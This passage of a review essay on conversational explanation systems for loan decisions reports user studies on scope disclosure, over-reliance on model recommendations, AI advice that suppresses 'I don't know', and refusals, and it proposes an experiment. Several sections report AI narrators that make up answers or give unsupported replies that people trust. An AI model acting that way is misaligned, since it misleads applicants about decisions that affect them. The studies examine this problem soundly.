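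| Run an explanation that can answer, and explain why it fits | An ICE curve for income, which varies the income and keeps everything else the same |

If the explanation on the screen already contains the answer, the system gives it and skips the last two steps. It states only the limit that matters for the question, because people given a complete list would have to work out which limits were relevant.

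The second step relies on the written entries about each explanation method, which form the system's knowledge base. In shortened form, two of them are:

| | Attribution | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shows what pushed one applicant's score up or down, and by how much | Shows how one applicant's score changes as a single factor changes |
| Mechanism | Compares the applicant's details with those of an average applicant | Tests different values of one factor and keeps the rest the same |
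| Boundaries | Doesn't predict the effect of a change or show what matters across applicants | Can't rank the factors, and applies only to this applicant |

GPT-5.1 makes the comparison and writes the reply, while ordinary software produces the numbers and charts. It chose an appropriate tool for 83 of 100 sampled questions. The boundaries include misreadings that recurred in the interviews, so the system may be worse at catching a misreading that nobody has recorded.

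### The experiment with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues then tested the system online with 316 participants. Half worked with attributions and half with ICE curves. Within each half, one group saw only the explanation and a short note about what it shows. A second group could also chat with a version of the system that stopped after the scope disclosure. A third used the full system, which added a further explanation.

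Everyone first studied two sample applicants. The researchers then took the chat away and asked five questions about each of two new applicants. Every question had the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was correct for six of the ten questions. The table shows how often people chose it when it was correct.

| Explanation | Explanation only | Scope disclosure | Disclosure and a further explanation |
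|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All the differences within each row are statistically significant. People did not raise these scores just by answering "cannot tell" to everything, because they also improved on the other four questions, where that answer was wrong. With attributions, correct answers to those four questions, which were within the explanation's scope, rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with disclosure and 80.4% with the full system.

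The comparison with the explanation-only groups probably overstates the chat's benefit. The chat groups spent about six minutes longer on the study. They were also told to find out what the explanation could and couldn't provide, and were given suggested questions about its limits. The test covered the same kinds of misreading that the researchers had put in the knowledge base.

Comparing the two chat groups is fairer, because they had the same instructions and took about the same time. Adding a further explanation raised accuracy by another 16.0 percentage points for attributions and 26.3 for ICE curves. The researchers suggest that the second explanation provides a contrast: someone who has seen an attribution rank the features can better understand why ICE curves don't. A simpler possibility is that people remember that a different chart answered that question. Even with the full system,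 participants got more than a third of the out-of-scope questions wrong.

People who received disclosure alone rated attributions as less detailed than people with no chat did, although both groups saw the same kind of chart. The full system removed this effect, and people found it more useful than disclosure alone. With ICE curves, the ratings for detail did not differ significantly. A lower rating isn't necessarily bad, since an attribution leaves a lot out and people may have judged it more accurately once they knew this.

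A language model classified 77.5% of the questions in the chat logs as out of scope. The required minimum of five questions per applicant and the suggested questions, which drew attention to the explanation's limits, may both have raised this share. In the full system, 65.2% of the out-of-scope questions led to a further explanation. Most of the others were about terminology or the model in general, and a narrator could answer some of those from general knowledge.

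### Agreeing with the model when it is wrong

The Navigator experiment tested what people understood but not whether they made better decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications each, first alone and then with a model's recommendation. The researchers chose applications so that the model was right seven times out of ten.

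One group saw only the recommendations. A second also had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP values, a counterfactual and a tool for trying other inputs. A third got the same methods through a chat with fixed menus, and a fourth used a version of that chat that compared the explanations with the person's own reasons. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4 chatbot, which called the methods as tools.

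| Measure | No explanations | Dashboard | Menu chat | Menu chat with feedback | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model in the end | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing at first | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the model was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
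| Made the right decision in the end | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

Every explanation interface made people more likely to agree with the model, including when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups. All five were less accurate than the model alone.

The drop from 57% to 11% in the fourth row is the most worrying result for a narrator that can run further analyses. GPT-4 had real tools, and people still abandoned nearly all of their correct answers when the model's answer differed. Haste doesn't explain the drop, because they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

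The exact figure is less certain. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so their score rests on at most three decisions. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the dashboard group on this measure, but He and colleagues report no significant difference between the GPT-4 group and the menu chat groups. They added the GPT-4 group after the main study and had not preregistered it.

The researchers also measured understanding of the features objectively, by comparing the three features participants said had most influenced their own decision with the model's SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations. This measure is indirect, because someone could know which features the model relied on and still think that others mattered more.

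People who felt that the explanations had helped them understand the features were more likely to give up a correct answer, and they were no more accurate overall. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works much better than they do.

The experiment can't show which replies caused the over-reliance, because He and colleagues did not separate the questions that the tools could answer from those they couldn't. The GPT-4 group asked 1,946 questions, including some about the chatbot's opinion, such as whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy. Unsupported replies may have misled people, or accurate ones may have impressed them too much. In the *SimXAI* user study, people gave many more correct answers with a tool-calling narrator, but that doesn't settle the cause either, because the tools could answer every question.

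Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, studied what people retain after they lose access to the assistant. In their pilot study, 42 people predicted bicycle rentals with the help of a deliberately flawed model that, for example, predicted more rentals in strong winds. Everyone saw charts of each feature's contribution. One group could also question a language model with access to the predictive model, while the other could read fixed answers to common questions.

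After losing this help, the two groups did about equally well at predicting rentals, describing the model's behavior and identifying where it went wrong. The pilot was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and many people made little use of the help. The pilot's questions are still a good example for other studies, because the correct answers came from the model's actual behavior and people couldn't rely on common sense about cycling.

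### When the AI makes up an answer

Evidence on narrators that make up answers is more indirect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult a language model that got almost all of them wrong.

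In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% with it. In a repeat with prewritten wrong answers, those rates were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while their share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

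Financial incentives helped only a little. When a correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, people with the AI got 17% right instead of 10%, but still declined only 2% of the time. They lost about 6 cents per question on average, although declining would have cost them nothing.

An applicant who asks about an income of 40 thousand can't check the reply either. If the narrator guesses, the applicant may consider the question settled and not call the bank. But the film trivia results may not apply to loans, because the participants had no explanation to compare with the AI's answer, and a wrong belief about a uniform has no consequences after the experiment. People might be more careful with their own loan, or more eager to believe good news about it.

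Asking people how much they trust a narrator wouldn't reveal the problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which people who saw only unfaithful explanations trusted the replies as much as people who saw only genuine ones. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, language models acting as judges were about as confident with a narrative for the wrong week as with the right one. The paper on false trust also cites a study in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones. That study gives some support to labelling general knowledge with its source.

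### How refusals affect other answers

A refusal can change how people treat the answers they do get. In a preregistered experiment, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions. One group got advice from an AI system on every decision. The other group knew the system advised selectively and got no advice on some decisions, which the researchers had picked at random. The advice was equally good in both groups.

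People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the system sometimes withheld it, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase to a lighter mental burden, because confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement.

One argument for declining to answer was that a narrator's guesses make its well-founded answers less credible. Refusals may have the same effect on applicants who feel out of their depth. Someone who has heard "I can't tell you that" several times may discount the true statement that the bank would approve them at 50 thousand. But the experiment withheld advice at random, and explaining why a particular explanation can't answer a question might do less damage. The experiment also measured whether people took advice, not whether they understood it.

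### An experiment to compare the three views

None of these studies compares the three views directly. The Navigator experiment had no narrator that made up answers. It also had no group that got a further explanation without the disclosure, although most tool-calling systems use that design. The researchers left this group out because they thought the interviews had shown it wouldn't work, but nine interviews are thin evidence for that decision.

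A better test could start from the two banks that give the narrator identical information, although one approves from 35 thousand up and the other only from 50 thousand up. Participants would play the applicant, and half would deal with each bank. Each group would get a different reply to "What if I earned 40?":

| Group | Reply |
|---|---|
| Explanation only | None, but as much time to study the explanation |
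| Unlabelled guess | "An income of 40 thousand would probably be enough." |
| Labelled guess | "Many lenders would accept 40 thousand, but I have no result from this bank for that income." |
| Scope disclosure | "This explanation covers your current income and one income at which the bank would approve you. It can't show what would happen at 40 thousand." |
| New run | The bank's actual decision at 40 thousand |
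| New run with disclosure | The scope disclosure, then the bank's actual decision |

The researchers should write the replies in advance, as Marcoccia and colleagues did in their repeat, so that everyone in a group gets the same wording. The guess would be right for only one of the two banks.

After the chat, participants would answer whether the bank would approve them at 40 thousand and whether the original explanation shows this. The two questions are easy to confuse. Someone who has seen a new run should know the answer to the first and still answer "no" to the second. The Navigator experiment tested only the second kind of knowledge, although the applicant mainly cares about the first.

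They would then decide what to do. Applying again at 40 thousand would earn 1 point if the bank approves and cost 4 if it refuses, while waiting until they earn 50 would earn nothing. If a guess is right for a share $r$ of banks, and a share $f$ of people act on it while the rest wait, it earns each person on average

$$f\,(5r - 4)$$

In this experiment $r$ is one half, so a guess that everyone followed would lose 1.5 points per person. That would bias the comparison against the first view if guesses about real lenders are right more often. So the experiment should measure only $f$, and researchers should estimate $r$ separately by comparing guesses with real scorers.

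A narrator that can't distinguish its right guesses from its wrong ones has to label both, which makes people less likely to act on either. By the formula, this helps when fewer than 80% of guesses are right and does harm when more are. A label could also help by prompting people to get better evidence, so participants should be able to pay a small fee to ask the bank. This would also show whether a scope disclosure leads people to ask the bank or just makes them give up.

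A final question should be about an income of 45 thousand, which the narrator never mentioned. People who saw a refusal at 40 might assume that 45 would fail too, though nothing they have seen rules out approval at 45. If the disclosure makes them less likely to assume this, it adds something the new run alone doesn't provide.

The questions about reasons and fairness need their own versions of the test. For fairness, participants could decide whether to complain about a scorer. A good reply would lead more people to complain about a scorer with a 30-point gap in approval rates than about one with no gap. The researchers should also ask participants beforehand how expert they feel, since this may change how refusals affect them. They should test everyone again a week later, because the Navigator participants took their test soon after the chat.

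With one decision per person, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who make a good decision in the two groups. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385 people per group, or about 2,300 in all. Comparing the groups separately for each bank would take twice as many.
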